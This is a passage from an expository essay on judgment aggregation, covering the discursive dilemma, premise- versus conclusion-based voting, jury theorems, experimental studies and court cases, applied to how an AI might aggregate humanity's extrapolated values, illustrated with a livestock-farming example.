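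Mongin shows that the theorem applies to the contract case if the judges vote on the legal rule as well as on the contract and the breach. If they take the rule for granted, the premises are too loosely connected for the theorem to apply, and majority voting on them never overrides a unanimous verdict. The livestock case works the same way. Once people dispute the link, majorities for *p* and *q* no longer guarantee that anybody accepts *r*. Real people would surely dispute many such links, since they seldom agree on exactly what a moral principle requires in practice.

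### What counts as a premise?

In a court, the law settles which questions are the premises. No such authority settles this for the people whose values an AI extrapolates, and List and Pettit say that nothing about a proposition marks it as a premise. Their only formal requirement is that the premises be logically independent, meaning that any combination of answers to them is possible. Otherwise, the group's votes on the premises could themselves be inconsistent.

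People can also reason in the opposite direction. Someone may be surer that the AI should not close every farm than of any general claim about suffering or enforcement. Suppose the base treats *p*, *q* and *r* as its premises and derives the link from them. These three are independent as long as the link is open, so this choice is permissible. In the original livestock case, the votes are yes, yes and no, which implies that the link is false. This choice of premises keeps farming legal, but it overrides the base's unanimous acceptance of the link.

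The result can also depend on how finely one divides the premises. Suppose that *p* combines two claims, that farm animals suffer a great deal and that such suffering should limit what people may do. Suppose also that 40 per cent of the base accept both claims, 30 per cent accept only the first, and 30 per cent accept only the second. If the base votes on *p* as a whole, *p* fails with 40 per cent, but if it votes on the two claims separately, each passes with 70 per cent. Whoever writes the questions can therefore turn a defeat into a win by splitting a premise whose parts must all hold, without changing anyone's mind.

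So the AI's makers would have a good deal of power over the outcome just by choosing the premises, which is awkward for a proposal meant to give them no larger vote than anyone else.

### Agreeing on what to do but not why

The conclusion-based procedure avoids these problems because the group does not vote on reasons. List connects it with what he calls the minimal liberal account, on which a group should decide what to do and leave its members to their own reasons. He contrasts this with a comprehensive deliberative account, on which a decision is legitimate only if the group has also publicly decided on reasons for it. He presents both as extremes and places most actual theories between them.

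List gives three arguments for the minimal account. When people already agree on what to do, agreeing on the reasons adds nothing practical. They may also be unable to agree on reasons. And an official reason can offend people who support the decision. If a state announced that it was protecting a habitat out of respect for God's creation, it would annoy atheists who supported the protection. Citizens can also agree that people have inalienable rights while disagreeing about where those rights come from, and a state gains little by picking a side. List calls such decisions "incompletely theorized", adapting a term from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, although Sunstein was writing about judges and elsewhere defends public deliberation in politics.

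This position looks attractive for an AI acting on behalf of humankind. People with very different religions and philosophies would have to live with the AI's decisions, and it could keep farming legal without announcing an official view for humankind of how much animals matter morally. The theorems also don't apply to this position, since a group that votes on a single question, or on several unconnected ones, can always follow the majority without contradicting itself.

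Between the extremes, List places the philosopher John Rawls, who would let a society settle political questions on which people of different outlooks can agree, and leave deeper ones undecided. This approach doesn't work for livestock. If the base decided when a common authority may enforce moral limits but left open how much animals matter, it would accept *q* and reject *r*. Since everyone accepts the link, it follows that *p* is false. Without voting on the moral importance of animals, the base would be committed to the sceptics' view of it, which two thirds of its members reject.

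Voting on *r* alone commits the base to much less, only to denying that *p* and *q* are both true, but the AI learns very little that it can use elsewhere. Suppose it later has to decide whether to help farmers who want to give up livestock voluntarily. The non-enforcers would probably favour helping, because no one is being forced, while the sceptics would see little point. The base's earlier "no" doesn't help the AI decide, because it came from both groups, whereas a judgment on *p* would give it some guidance.

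An AI able to work out people's volitions once could presumably do so for every new case, whereas a disbanded committee could not be asked again. That makes the lack of reasons less serious for an AI than for most groups, although separate votes on connected decisions could still contradict each other. People would also find it hard to predict the AI's next decisions, since its past ones would not follow from principles it had to apply again.

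### Agreement for opposite reasons

Even when everyone agrees on the conclusion, the agreement may not be worth much. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) imagines a poor, traditional country separated by a river from a richer, more modern neighbour. Everyone in the poor country wants a bridge. Some want the old way of life to end, and they expect the bridge to end it by bringing in many foreign goods and people. The rest want to keep the old way of life, and they expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience because they think the country is too small to interest foreign businesses.

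Suppose one camp thinks the flood is 80 per cent likely and hopes for it, while the other thinks it is 20 per cent likely and dreads it. Both camps then think the bridge has an 80 per cent chance of turning out as they wish. They can't both be right about the odds, and one of them will regret the bridge once it is open.

Mongin calls this "spurious unanimity" and argues that it gives an outsider no reason to build the bridge. He says that someone who acts for a group should have reasons for what they do, and that a bare preference is not a reason. The only reasons available are the members' own, and those conflict here. He concludes only that the members' agreement doesn't settle whether to build the bridge, not that the outsider should refuse.

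Mongin assumes that everyone is highly reflective and can give reasons, so the problem does not come from confused or thoughtless people. Extrapolation would help in the bridge case, because people who knew more would presumably come to agree about the likely flow of goods. But Mongin argues that unanimity can be spurious even when nobody is uncertain about the facts, and the same is true of majorities. The non-enforcers and the sceptics both vote against ending farming, but they disagree with each other on both *p* and *q*. Two thirds of the base reject each objection to the ban.

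The bridge case is worse than the livestock case. With the bridge, each camp's reason in favour is, by the other camp's values, a reason against. With livestock, either objection would be enough if it were sound, and the non-enforcers gain no reason to want a ban from learning that the sceptics don't object to enforcement. Similarly, a legislator who values the habitat for science has no reason to withdraw her support when she learns that a colleague values it for religion. Mongin's definition of spurious agreement seems too wide, because it covers any agreement without shared reasons, and his conclusion is strongest when the reasons conflict. He is also more lenient about votes than about preferences. He thinks spurious agreement among voters is a difficulty for democracy, but not enough to call the people's authority into question.

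Another of his examples shows that a unanimous conclusion can mislead even when people want the same things. An urn holds many black balls and very few white ones. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, and an observer asks both whether the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd or even. Both say odd, which each would say only after drawing a white ball and assuming that the other had drawn a black one. The observer can therefore work out that both drew white and the total is even. The two would have changed their answers if they had shared what they saw. This example matters less for extrapolated people, who would know more, but it clearly shows that a vote on the conclusion can lose information that the voters had.

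### Which procedure do people prefer?

If arguments don't settle the choice, one might ask people which procedure they think is right. Bonnefon (2007), in *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?*, told 1,092 people about seven administrators deciding whether to move an employee to a new post that required someone young and trilingual. Four administrators thought the employee was young and four thought the employee was trilingual, but only two thought the employee was both. The participants read a description of each procedure and rated which they agreed with more.

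Bonnefon varied two things. For some participants, the post was one that everybody wanted, and for others it was one that nobody wanted. For some, the second requirement was long experience in managing teams, which young people seldom have. The share who preferred voting on the premises was:

| | Requirements that go together easily | Requirements that seldom go together |
|---|---|---|
| Post that everybody wanted | 50% | 52% |
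| Post that nobody wanted | 35% | 42% |

Some of the remaining participants had no preference, so these figures do not mean that 65 per cent of any group favoured voting on the conclusion. Most participants found a single vote on the conclusion simpler, and how simple they found it predicted their choice far better than either factor Bonnefon varied.

In a later study, *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, Bonnefon (2009) had the same people judge two versions of a similar case. Seven experts assessed whether an employee was "competent and motivated" in one version and "incompetent and unmotivated" in the other, with the same pattern of votes in both. Among 260 participants, 61 per cent gave the premise-based answer in the positive version, but only 45 per cent did so in the negative one. Another 244 people judged a case with "or" in place of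 "and", and 57 per cent gave the conclusion-based answer when the wording was positive, compared with 44 per cent when it was negative. In all four versions, a majority chose the answer more favourable to the employee. Everyone saw the positive version first, so the order may have had some effect, although Bonnefon thinks this unlikely.

Bonnefon (2011), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, a New Challenge for Behavioral Psychologists*, suggests that people have no fixed preference and choose whichever procedure is more likely to avoid the mistake that worries them. He also reports that many people in his pilot studies could not apply the premise-based procedure correctly. He contrasts people's preferences with research on juries, in which groups that discussed the facts before the verdict worked more carefully and were more satisfied. In one experiment with mock juries, even members who disagreed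 with the final decision were more satisfied.

Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues (2017), in *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence*, studied a different choice, whether a divided committee should follow the majority or declare itself undecided. They showed 400 Americans how ten-member committees had voted on the arguments for and against a conclusion, but no votes on the conclusion itself. In 64 per cent of answers, participants wanted the committee to accept the conclusion that the majority's views on the arguments supported. The share was 68 per cent when the decision harmed nobody in particular and 59 per cent when it harmed someone specific, such as a football player banned for three games. Telling participants that every committee member would have to defend the decision in public or share the blame if it proved wrong made no detectable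 difference. People seem fairly willing to derive a decision from majority votes on the reasons, but the experiment does not show whether they would do so if they saw that most members opposed the result.

These findings count against Kornhauser and Sager's idea of a "metavote" on which procedure to use. If people choose a procedure partly for its result, a metavote largely repeats the vote on the conclusion. In the livestock case, the reformers would vote for the premise-based procedure, and the non-enforcers and the sceptics would outvote them. Extrapolated people might be more principled and less sensitive to wording than Bonnefon's participants, but they too would know what result each procedure would give.

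### Ratings and constitutions

AI developers already face a version of this choice. They commonly train language models on ratings, showing people several possible answers to a request and asking which is best. This resembles voting on conclusions, since raters judge the answers and need not agree on why one is better. Developers also write general principles for a model to follow, in documents called constitutions or model specifications. If members of the public vote on the principles and the model then applies them, that resembles voting on premises.

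The two methods can lead to different behavior in a model for the same reason that the two procedures can reach different judgments. Suppose a user plans to fast for five days and asks an assistant only for a recipe for the first meal afterwards. Everyone agrees that the assistant should add a warning if and only if it ought to look after its users' health and may give unrequested advice. If the public divides on these principles as the base does on livestock, two thirds accept each principle but only one third accept both. A constitution containing both principles would have the assistant add the warning. But two thirds of the public would rate the answer without the warning higher, so a model trained on the public's ratings would learn to leave it out.

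The comparison is imperfect on both sides. A bare vote against ending farming gives no guidance on new cases, whereas a model trained on many ratings extends the patterns it learns to requests that no rater saw. The model therefore has something like general principles, but nobody voted on them, and they are hard to identify, let alone contest. People can inspect and dispute a constitution, but particular answers do not follow by logic alone from principles such as "look after users' health". The model has to interpret the principles, so the link between principle and answer is also open to dispute. When that link is open to dispute, voting on premises can produce results that nobody wants.

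A developer can use both methods and compare them. When people dislike an answer that follows from principles they approved, the developer can either revise the principles or train the model to follow them anyway. Pettit's groups face the same choice about their premises but make it themselves, whereas here the developer makes it unless the public also gets a say.

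## Which procedure is more likely to reach the right answer?

Overriding a unanimous "no" is easier to justify if majorities are usually right about the premises. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet made the classic argument that they are, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. His jury theorem applies when a group votes on one yes-or-no question with a correct answer, each member has the same better-than-even chance of getting it right, and members make their mistakes independently. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

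The theorem covers a single question, but the discursive dilemma involves several. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, extended the theorem to compare the two procedures, assuming that the premises and the conclusion are each true or false. Below, a member's competence is their chance of being right about a premise.

### Three members who are right 60 per cent of the time

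Suppose three people judge the livestock question. Each has a 0.6 probability of being right about *p*, and the same for *q*. Being right about one premise makes a person no more likely to be right about the other. Everyone accepts the link, so each person accepts *r* if and only if they accept both premises.

If *p* and *q* are both true, so is *r*. The chance that at least two of the three members are right about *p* is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648, and the same is true for *q*. The premise-based procedure needs both majorities to be right, which happens with probability 0.648², or 42 per cent. Under the conclusion-based procedure, a member votes for *r* only if they get both premises right, which happens 36 per cent of the time. A majority of the three accepts *r* only 30 per cent of the time, less often than one member would alone.

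If *p* is true and *q* is false, *r* is false, and the group errs only by accepting it. The premise-based procedure does so when the majority is right about *p* and wrong about *q*, with a probability of 0.648 × 0.352, or 23 per cent. One member would make this mistake 24 per cent of the time, but two out of three do so only 15 per cent of the time. The same arithmetic fills in the rest of this table, which gives the chance of a correct answer on *r* and adds a group of 101 for comparison:

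| | Premise-based, 3 members | Conclusion-based, 3 members | Premise-based, 101 members | Conclusion-based, 101 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both premises true | 42% | 30% | 96% | 0.2% |
| One premise true | 77% | 85% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| Neither premise true | 88% | 93% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The conclusion-based procedure does better whenever the right answer is "no", because it nearly always produces a "no". With 101 members, its output gives almost no information about the right answer.

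### Right for the right reasons

Some of the correct answers in the lower rows are due to luck. If *p* is true and *q* is false, a person who gets both wrong still correctly rejects *r*. Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore also ask how often a group is right for the right reasons. This requires a correct majority on each premise under the premise-based procedure, and a single majority whose members are each right about both premises under the conclusion-based procedure.

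With three members, the chances are 42 per cent for the premise-based procedure and 30 per cent for the conclusion-based one in every row of the table. The premise-based procedure can never do worse by this standard, because if most members are right about both premises, most are also right about each one. But when only one premise is true, nearly half of its 77 per cent success rate comes from cases where the group is wrong about a premise and still reaches the right conclusion.

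If the AI only has to decide about farms, a correct "no" reached from a wrong premise is as good as any other. If it will also rely on the group's views of *p* and *q* when it decides about fishing or animal experiments, a wrong premise will cause trouble there. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, add that some philosophers count a true belief as knowledge whenever a reliable method produced it. On that view, the conclusion-based procedure can sometimes be the better source of knowledge, even though it doesn't reveal the reasons for its answer.

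### How often the premises are true, and which mistakes are worse

Suppose each premise has an even chance of being true, independently of the other. Then *r* is false three quarters of the time. On average across the rows of the table, three members get *r* right 71 per cent of the time by voting on the premises and 73 per cent of the time by voting on the conclusion. They would do better voting on the premises only if each premise were true more than about 62 per cent of the time. With 101 members, the figures are 98 per cent for voting on the premises and 75 per cent for voting on the conclusion, which is no better than rejecting *r* without voting. Bovens and Rabinowicz find more generally that the premise-based procedure is usually more reliable, but that the conclusion-based one can do better when the group is small, its members are not very competent, and the premises are seldom true.

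Small groups do badly when they vote on the premises because a narrow majority among a few people is weak evidence. In the contract case, each premise passes by two votes to one. If the judges have a competence of 0.6 and each premise started as an even bet, one vote in favour cancels the vote against, and the remaining vote makes the premise 60 per cent likely. The chance that both are true is then 36 per cent. So the defendant is probably not liable, and the court should follow the vote on liability unless its judges have a competence above 0.71. The livestock base also divides two to one on each premise, but with billions of surplus votes. If the model fitted that base, it would be practically certain that *p*, *q* and therefore *r* were true.

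These averages give a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" equal weight. Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, allow the weights to differ. They compare the chance of rejecting a true conclusion with the chance of accepting a false one when only one premise is true, the case where that mistake is most likely. If the two mistakes count equally, the premise-based procedure is better for every odd-sized group of three or more and every competence above one half. With three members of competence 0.6, the conclusion-based procedure is better only if a wrong "yes" counts more than one and a half times as much as a wrong "no". An AI's makers could easily think that wrongly ending livestock farming is that much worse than wrongly continuing it, or the reverse. But in a group of 101, a wrong "yes" would have to count more than 40 times as much, because the premise-based procedure so rarely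 produces one.

Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger (2009), in *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, reach a similar view using the example of a city council deciding whether to build a harbour near a marine reserve. Their benchmark is an outsider who knows how competent the members are and how likely each premise was before the vote, and who draws the best possible inference from the votes. With eleven members and premises that are true 70 per cent of the time, the premise-based procedure does almost as well as this outsider. They recommend voting on the criteria for a decision instead of the decision itself, except in small groups whose members are barely competent.

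### Why large, competent groups still contradict themselves

In a very large group, the share of members who accept a true premise is close to their competence, *c*, and if both premises are true, the share who accept both is close to *c*². A majority then accepts the conclusion only if *c*² is above one half, so *c* must be above √½, or about 0.71. List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, proves that if competence lies between 0.5 and 0.71 and both premises are true, the chance that majority voting gives an inconsistent result approaches one as the group grows. If either premise is false, that chance approaches zero. On these assumptions, a large group that accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion is almost certainly wrong about the conclusion.

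Hartmann and colleagues find the same threshold for the conclusion-based procedure. They also test a compromise that picks the consistent set of judgments closest to the members' average view, which needs a competence of about 0.62. The conclusion-based threshold rises as premises are added, to 0.79 for three premises and 0.93 for ten. A large group whose members are right about each premise nine times in ten would therefore vote down a conclusion that followed from ten true premises.

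List shows that when any one reason is enough, voting on conclusions is biased toward accepting the proposal, so it is not always the cautious choice. Suppose the workers will install a time clock if it would raise productivity or reassure everyone, but it would do neither. A worker with a competence of 0.6 correctly rejects both reasons only 36 per cent of the time, so a large workforce will vote to install the clock.

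Dietrich and List (2026) prove a theorem that seems to support the opposite conclusion. If members judge independently, are equally reliable, and are competent on every issue, the majority becomes practically certain to be right on every issue as the group grows. The same holds for the median on numerical questions. Since the truth is consistent, the chance of an inconsistent collective view approaches zero.

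The theorem does not apply to members with a competence of 0.6 on each premise, because they are not competent on every issue. When both premises are true, they are right about *r* only 36 per cent of the time, because an error on either premise makes them reject *r*. Dietrich and List themselves call the theorem's assumptions "very unrealistic".

Much also depends on how a person's judgments on the two premises are related. List notes that if people are always right about both or wrong about both, they are as reliable on the conclusion as on the premises, and the two procedures never disagree. If people who are right about one premise tend to be wrong about the other, the gap between the procedures widens. In the extreme case, only a fraction 2*c* − 1 of the members are right about both, and the conclusion-based procedure needs a competence above 0.75. The livestock base leans toward this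 second pattern. If its members judged *p* and *q* independently, with two thirds accepting each, one ninth would reject both, but nobody does.

All these comparisons assume that people judge the premises and then work out the conclusion. Hartmann and colleagues defend this assumption for matters like the harbour, where council members can study a file on each premise. They assign people a level of competence only on such "elementary" questions. Moral judgment may work differently, since people can be surer of *r* than of the premises. If they are also more often right about *r*, their votes on it are better evidence than their votes on the premises. If each member of a large group independently had a 60 per cent chance of being right about *r*, whether it was true or false, a direct majority vote on *r* would almost certainly reach the right answer.

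### Does a broader base judge better?

Condorcet's theorem seems to favour extrapolating the values of as many people as possible. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) consider whether the theorem supports letting the people an AI affects decide its constraints, instead of experts on ethics. They object that real voters almost never meet the theorem's conditions, and that experts could use the theorem too, by voting among themselves.

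The argument for a broader base also depends on what its members vote on. If both premises are true and competence is 0.6, one person gets *r* right 36 per cent of the time, three people voting on the conclusion 30 per cent, and 101 people 0.2 per cent. Adding people makes the judgment worse in this case unless they vote on the premises or have a competence above 0.71. When they vote on the premises, a majority of a thousand independent people with a competence of 0.6 is practically certain to be right about each one, so accuracy alone is no reason to include eight billion.

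Independence is the hardest condition for an extrapolated base to meet, because a single AI would extrapolate everyone, and a flaw in its method could push billions of volitions the same way. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that the theorem still holds under some shared influence, such as an opinion leader whom voters sometimes follow, but it can withstand only a little when competence is low. If each person has a chance *s* of adopting a shared mistake and is otherwise right 60 per cent of the time, the share who are right is 0.6 × (1 − *s*), which drops below one half once *s* exceeds one sixth.

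Dietrich and List prove a weaker theorem for such cases. They assume only that shared evidence misleads most people less often than it leads them to the right answer. Larger groups are then still more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability does not approach certainty. For example, if the evidence misleads most people in one case out of ten, a group of any size will be right at most about nine times out of ten.

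Finally, a procedure can reach the right answer only if there is one. Steingrüber and Baum see a tension here, because people often want AI's values decided democratically because they doubt that ethics has objective answers. But someone can consistently doubt that there is a fact about how much animal suffering matters and still think that, if there is one, a majority is more likely than not to find it. That second belief needs its own support, because the theorem also implies that if people are right less than half the time, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be wrong. Majorities have been wrong about ethics before, as when most people in many societies accepted slavery.

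For some questions, we can check whether a group's answer is right. Dietrich and List describe the statistician Francis Galton's 1907 report on about 800 people who guessed the weight of an ox at an English agricultural fair. Their median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Nobody has a comparable way to check whether people are right about *p*.

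## How often would a large group contradict itself?

The theorems show that majority voting fails for some combinations of views, but not how common those combinations are. If they were rare enough, a base might keep majority voting and give up universal domain, the requirement that the rule work for every possible combination of views.

With two premises, a group contradicts itself when most members accept each premise but fewer than half accept both. We can write the same condition in terms of objectors. Let *x* be the share of the group who reject *p*, *y* the share who reject *q*, and *d* the share who reject both. The conflict then arises exactly when

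*x* < ½, *y* < ½ and *x* + *y* − *d* > ½.

The base contradicts itself when the objectors to each premise are a minority but together make up a majority. Suppose that 40 per cent of the base reject *p* and 40 per cent reject *q*. If these are the same people, only 40 per cent oppose *r* and the majority's views are consistent. If nobody rejects both, 80 per cent oppose *r* and the base contradicts itself. With these figures, the contradiction arises whenever fewer than 30 per cent of the base reject both premises. The result therefore depends on how much the two groups of objectors overlap, as well as on how popular each premise is.

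### Small groups and large ones

List calculates the chance of a conflict by assuming that each member independently has a fixed probability of holding each of the four possible positions. In the simplest case all four are equally likely, so three people's positions can combine in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equally likely ways. A conflict occurs only when one person accepts both premises, one accepts only *p* and one accepts only *q*. This happens in six of the 64 combinations, so the chance is about 9.4 per cent.

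As the group grows, the chance that it contradicts itself rises towards 25 per cent. Only about a quarter of a large group accepts both premises, so a majority almost certainly rejects *r*. But each premise has an even chance of getting a narrow majority, and both get one a quarter of the time.

That figure holds only if opinion is perfectly balanced. The next table gives the chance of a conflict for other probabilities. List calculated all the rows except the last, which comes from applying his formula to a group where nobody rejects both premises.

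| Both premises | Only *p* | Only *q* | Neither | 3 members | 101 members | 1,001 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 9% | 25% | 25% |
| 26% | 25% | 25% | 24% | 10% | 34% | 54% |
| 49% | 20% | 20% | 11% | 12% | 58% | 74% |
| 51% | 20% | 20% | 9% | 12% | 42% | 26% |
| 55% | 20% | 20% | 5% | 13% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 19% | 96% | over 99.9% |

In the second row, a shift of one percentage point makes the chance of contradiction approach 100 per cent as the group grows. The third and fourth rows differ by only two points in the share who accept both premises, but the chance approaches 100 per cent in one and zero in the other. In a group of three, the spread of opinion matters much less, because luck decides who is on the panel.

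In a group of eight billion people, chance hardly matters. Almost any set of probabilities for people's views makes inconsistent collective judgments either practically certain or practically impossible. Whether people form their views independently also matters little, because an AI that counts everyone doesn't need to predict what share of people hold each set of views, though we don't know what shares it would find.

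If we know nothing about the shares, we can treat every possible division of the group among the four positions as equally likely, an assumption List also considers in the published version of his article, *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (2005). For a very large group, the chance of a contradiction is then one in eight. By symmetry, both premises have majority support in a quarter of the divisions. That quarter includes every division in which more than half the group accepts both premises, and these make up an eighth of all divisions. The remaining eighth produce the conflict. This is not a forecast, because real groups are not equally likely to divide in every possible way. But it is a reason not to treat the conflict as extremely rare, especially for an AI that would have to settle thousands of connected questions.

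List concludes that the conflict is likely under plausible conditions. He relies mainly on his result for people who are only moderately reliable at recognizing true premises, which is weak evidence about questions like *p* if they have no right answer.

### More premises

With more premises, it is less likely that all of them pass, but when they do, the conclusion is more likely to fail. Suppose again that every division of a very large group is equally likely. With two premises, a conflict occurs in half of the divisions where each premise has a majority. With three premises, it occurs in fifteen out of sixteen, because more than half the group rarely gives the same three answers.

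Strong support for each premise can rule the conflict out. If the percentages of people who reject each premise add up to less than 50, a majority must accept all the premises and therefore the conclusion. Support above 75 per cent for each premise is enough when there are two premises, and support above 95 per cent is enough when there are ten. Few contested moral claims have 95 per cent support, and a decision as large as closing every livestock farm could easily rest on ten such claims.

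### When people line up in order

Large groups can be safe for a different reason. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved that majority voting never contradicts itself if the members are "unidimensionally aligned". This means that we can arrange them in a line so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it stand on one side of all those who reject it. Here are five people with views on livestock, arranged from the most to the least willing to restrict farming:

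| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| *q* | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| *r* | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

Along any row, the answer changes only once. The majority's answers match those of Person 3, who stands in the middle. Any majority contains at least three of the five people, all standing together at one end of the line, so it must include the person in the middle. The group's judgments are therefore that person's judgments, which are consistent. In a group with an even number of members, every majority includes both people in the middle, and the group lacks a view only when those two disagree, which happens only when the vote is tied.

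The members need not agree on any answer. List interprets alignment as agreement on what the disagreement is about, such as how liberal or conservative to be, with each proposition having a point on that scale where people switch from accepting it to rejecting it. He proves that, for aligned groups, majority voting is the only rule that satisfies anonymity and systematicity and gives consistent, deductively closed judgments on everything except ties. So if the base were sure to be aligned, no one would have to choose among rules.

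A shared scale doesn't guarantee consistency by itself, though. Suppose Persons 1 and 2 accept only *p*, Person 3 accepts both premises, and Persons 4 and 5 accept only *q*. They can still be ordered from those who care most about animals to those who care most about authority. But Person 3, the only supporter of *r*, is in the middle with opponents on both sides. The group accepts *p* and *q* by three to two each, but rejects *r* by four to one.

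On the livestock agenda, alignment fails as soon as the group contains one person who accepts both premises, one who accepts only *p*, and one who accepts only *q*. In a base of billions, all three will exist, so we shouldn't expect alignment to hold exactly, but majority judgments can be consistent without it. If only 2 per cent of the base accept *q* without *p*, then *q* passes only when more than 48 per cent accept both premises, and *r* fails only when fewer than 50 per cent do. A conflict can arise only within that two-point band. Majority judgments are also consistent whenever more than half the base agree on every proposition on the agenda, whatever the rest believe.

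So the livestock base contradicts itself only because it has many non-enforcers and many sceptics. If nearly everyone who doubted that animal suffering is weighty enough also rejected enforcement, there would be few sceptics and a contradiction would be unlikely. There is no obvious reason to expect this, because how much someone cares about animals is a different matter from how far they trust a common authority. A later section considers whether reflection would align these views.

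List's result also allows different orders for logically separate topics, so people could line up one way on animals and another on taxes. This helps a committee with a short agenda more than it would help an AI, whose decisions would often involve several topics at once.

*The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi 2018) shows that, with an odd number of voters, majority judgments are consistent however people vote exactly when we can express all the logical links between propositions as constraints on at most two propositions each. Any two majorities share at least one member, whose own views are consistent, so no two majority judgments can contradict each other. Three majorities may have no member in common, so the dilemma can arise when a link ties three propositions together and can't be broken into pairs, as with the link between *p*, *q* and *r*.

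### Has it happened?

Courts provide the clearest examples, because judges often publish their views on each issue. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), a jury had convicted Oreste Fulminante of murdering his stepdaughter after hearing that he confessed to a fellow prisoner. The prisoner was a paid FBI informant who had offered to protect him from other inmates. Fulminante was entitled to a new trial if the informant had coerced the confession, unless the court could treat the use of a coerced confession as a "harmless error", one that made no difference to the verdict, and judged that it was harmless in this case. The justices' own views were as follows:

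| | Coerced? | Can such an error ever be harmless? | Harmless here? | New trial, on their own views? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | yes | no | no | yes |
| Scalia | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Kennedy | no | yes | no | no |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | no | yes | yes | no |
| Souter | no | yes | no stated view | no |
| Majority | yes (5–4) | yes (5–4) | no (5–3) | no (5–4) |

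The majority's answers on the three issues require a new trial, but five of the nine justices held views that implied Fulminante should not get one. Justice Kennedy thought the confession was voluntary, but he accepted the majority's finding of coercion so that the Arizona court would have a "clear mandate". His vote gave Fulminante a new trial, so in effect the court followed the premise-based procedure.

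The same court did the opposite in *McDonald v. City of Chicago* (2010), which held that states and cities, like the federal government, must respect the constitutional right to keep guns. Five justices voted for that result, but four relied on one clause of the Constitution and the fifth on another, so neither ground had a majority. Cohen (2012) argues that gun rights won only because the court counted votes on the outcome rather than on each issue.

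Legal scholars have found only about twenty voting paradoxes in the many thousands of cases the Supreme Court has decided. But they can't detect a paradox unless the opinions show what each justice thought about each issue. When justices discuss a case and join one another's opinions, they may also settle some conflicts before anyone outside the Court sees them.

Evidence about large groups comes mostly from votes on several proposals at once. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, show that when people vote separately on three proposals, the winning combination can be the one that the fewest voters chose. They found that none of about 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County had chosen the winning combination on 28 statewide proposals in 1990. But 28 yes-or-no questions have over 268 million possible combinations of answers, so more than 99 per cent of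 the combinations were bound to get no votes.

A smaller set of questions from the same ballot is more informative. Voters passed two of three proposals to borrow money for the environment and rejected the other. Fewer than 6 per cent had voted for that combination, while 26 per cent had voted for all three and 25 per cent for none. Brams and colleagues also examined the two most important House of Representatives votes of 1993, on the federal budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement. The House passed both, but only 18 per cent of its members had voted for both. Another 32 per cent supported only the budget, 36 per cent only the trade agreement, and 14 per cent neither.

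Those shares meet the condition for a conflict, since just over half the members accepted each bill and 82 per cent rejected at least one. The House still didn't contradict itself, because a legislature can consistently pass two bills even if few members support both. According to Grandi, such a result is the same kind of paradox as the discursive dilemma when every voter respects a constraint that the outcome breaks, such as a budget that can pay for only two of three projects. List suggests that a separate vote on the winning combination of environmental proposals would presumably have failed, which would also have made the results inconsistent. But this is uncertain, because a voter who opposed one proposal might still have preferred the package to nothing.

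Voting by party seems to make such results less common, as expected if parties line people up along a single scale. Brams and colleagues compared the votes for president with those for each chamber of Congress in five presidential elections from 1976 to 1992. The winning pair of parties was also the most popular pair in eight of the ten comparisons, and the second most popular in the other two. But they had to treat whole states and districts as single voters, which hides individuals who split their votes.

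None of this evidence gives a reliable rate. Most of these cases became known because they show the pattern, and List describes the Californian evidence as anecdotal. Measuring the rate would require many sets of connected questions, with the same people's answers to every question in each set. Official results usually report only the total for each question. The AI in Yudkowsky's proposal would have everyone's answers, so it could check for a conflict before acting on a majority. Its makers would still have to decide in advance what it should do if it found one.

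## Can a group answer every question consistently and still respond to its members?

If a base's majority judgments conflict, it can still answer every question consistently by giving up independence, so that its answer to one question depends partly on what its members think about the others. The premise-based procedure is one of several ways to do this.

### Settling questions in order

The simplest way for a group to stay consistent is to take the questions one at a time. The group votes on each question unless its earlier answers settle it, in which case the group accepts whatever follows from them. List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, calls this "priority to the past". The group can never contradict itself, because it never accepts anything that conflicts with its earlier answers.

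In the livestock case with equal thirds, the first two votes always settle the third question:

| Order | First two answers | What follows | Whose view this is |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*, *q*, *r* | *p* yes, *q* yes | *r* yes | the reformers' |
| *p*, *r*, *q* | *p* yes, *r* no | *q* no | the non-enforcers' |
| *q*, *r*, *p* | *q* yes, *r* no | *p* no | the sceptics' |

Swapping the first two questions doesn't change the result, so the six possible orders give three outcomes. In each, the base overrules the two-thirds majority on the last question. The first row shows the premise-based procedure. If the base also votes on the link, and does so last, it will already have accepted *p* and *q* and rejected *r*, so it must reject the link even though every member accepts it.

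List proves that taking questions in two different orders can lead to opposite answers exactly when the views the group starts with are inconsistent. A group whose majority judgments are consistent can therefore take its questions in any order without changing the answers. But no process of this kind can rule out path-dependence if it treats members equally, always gives complete answers and works for every combination of views.

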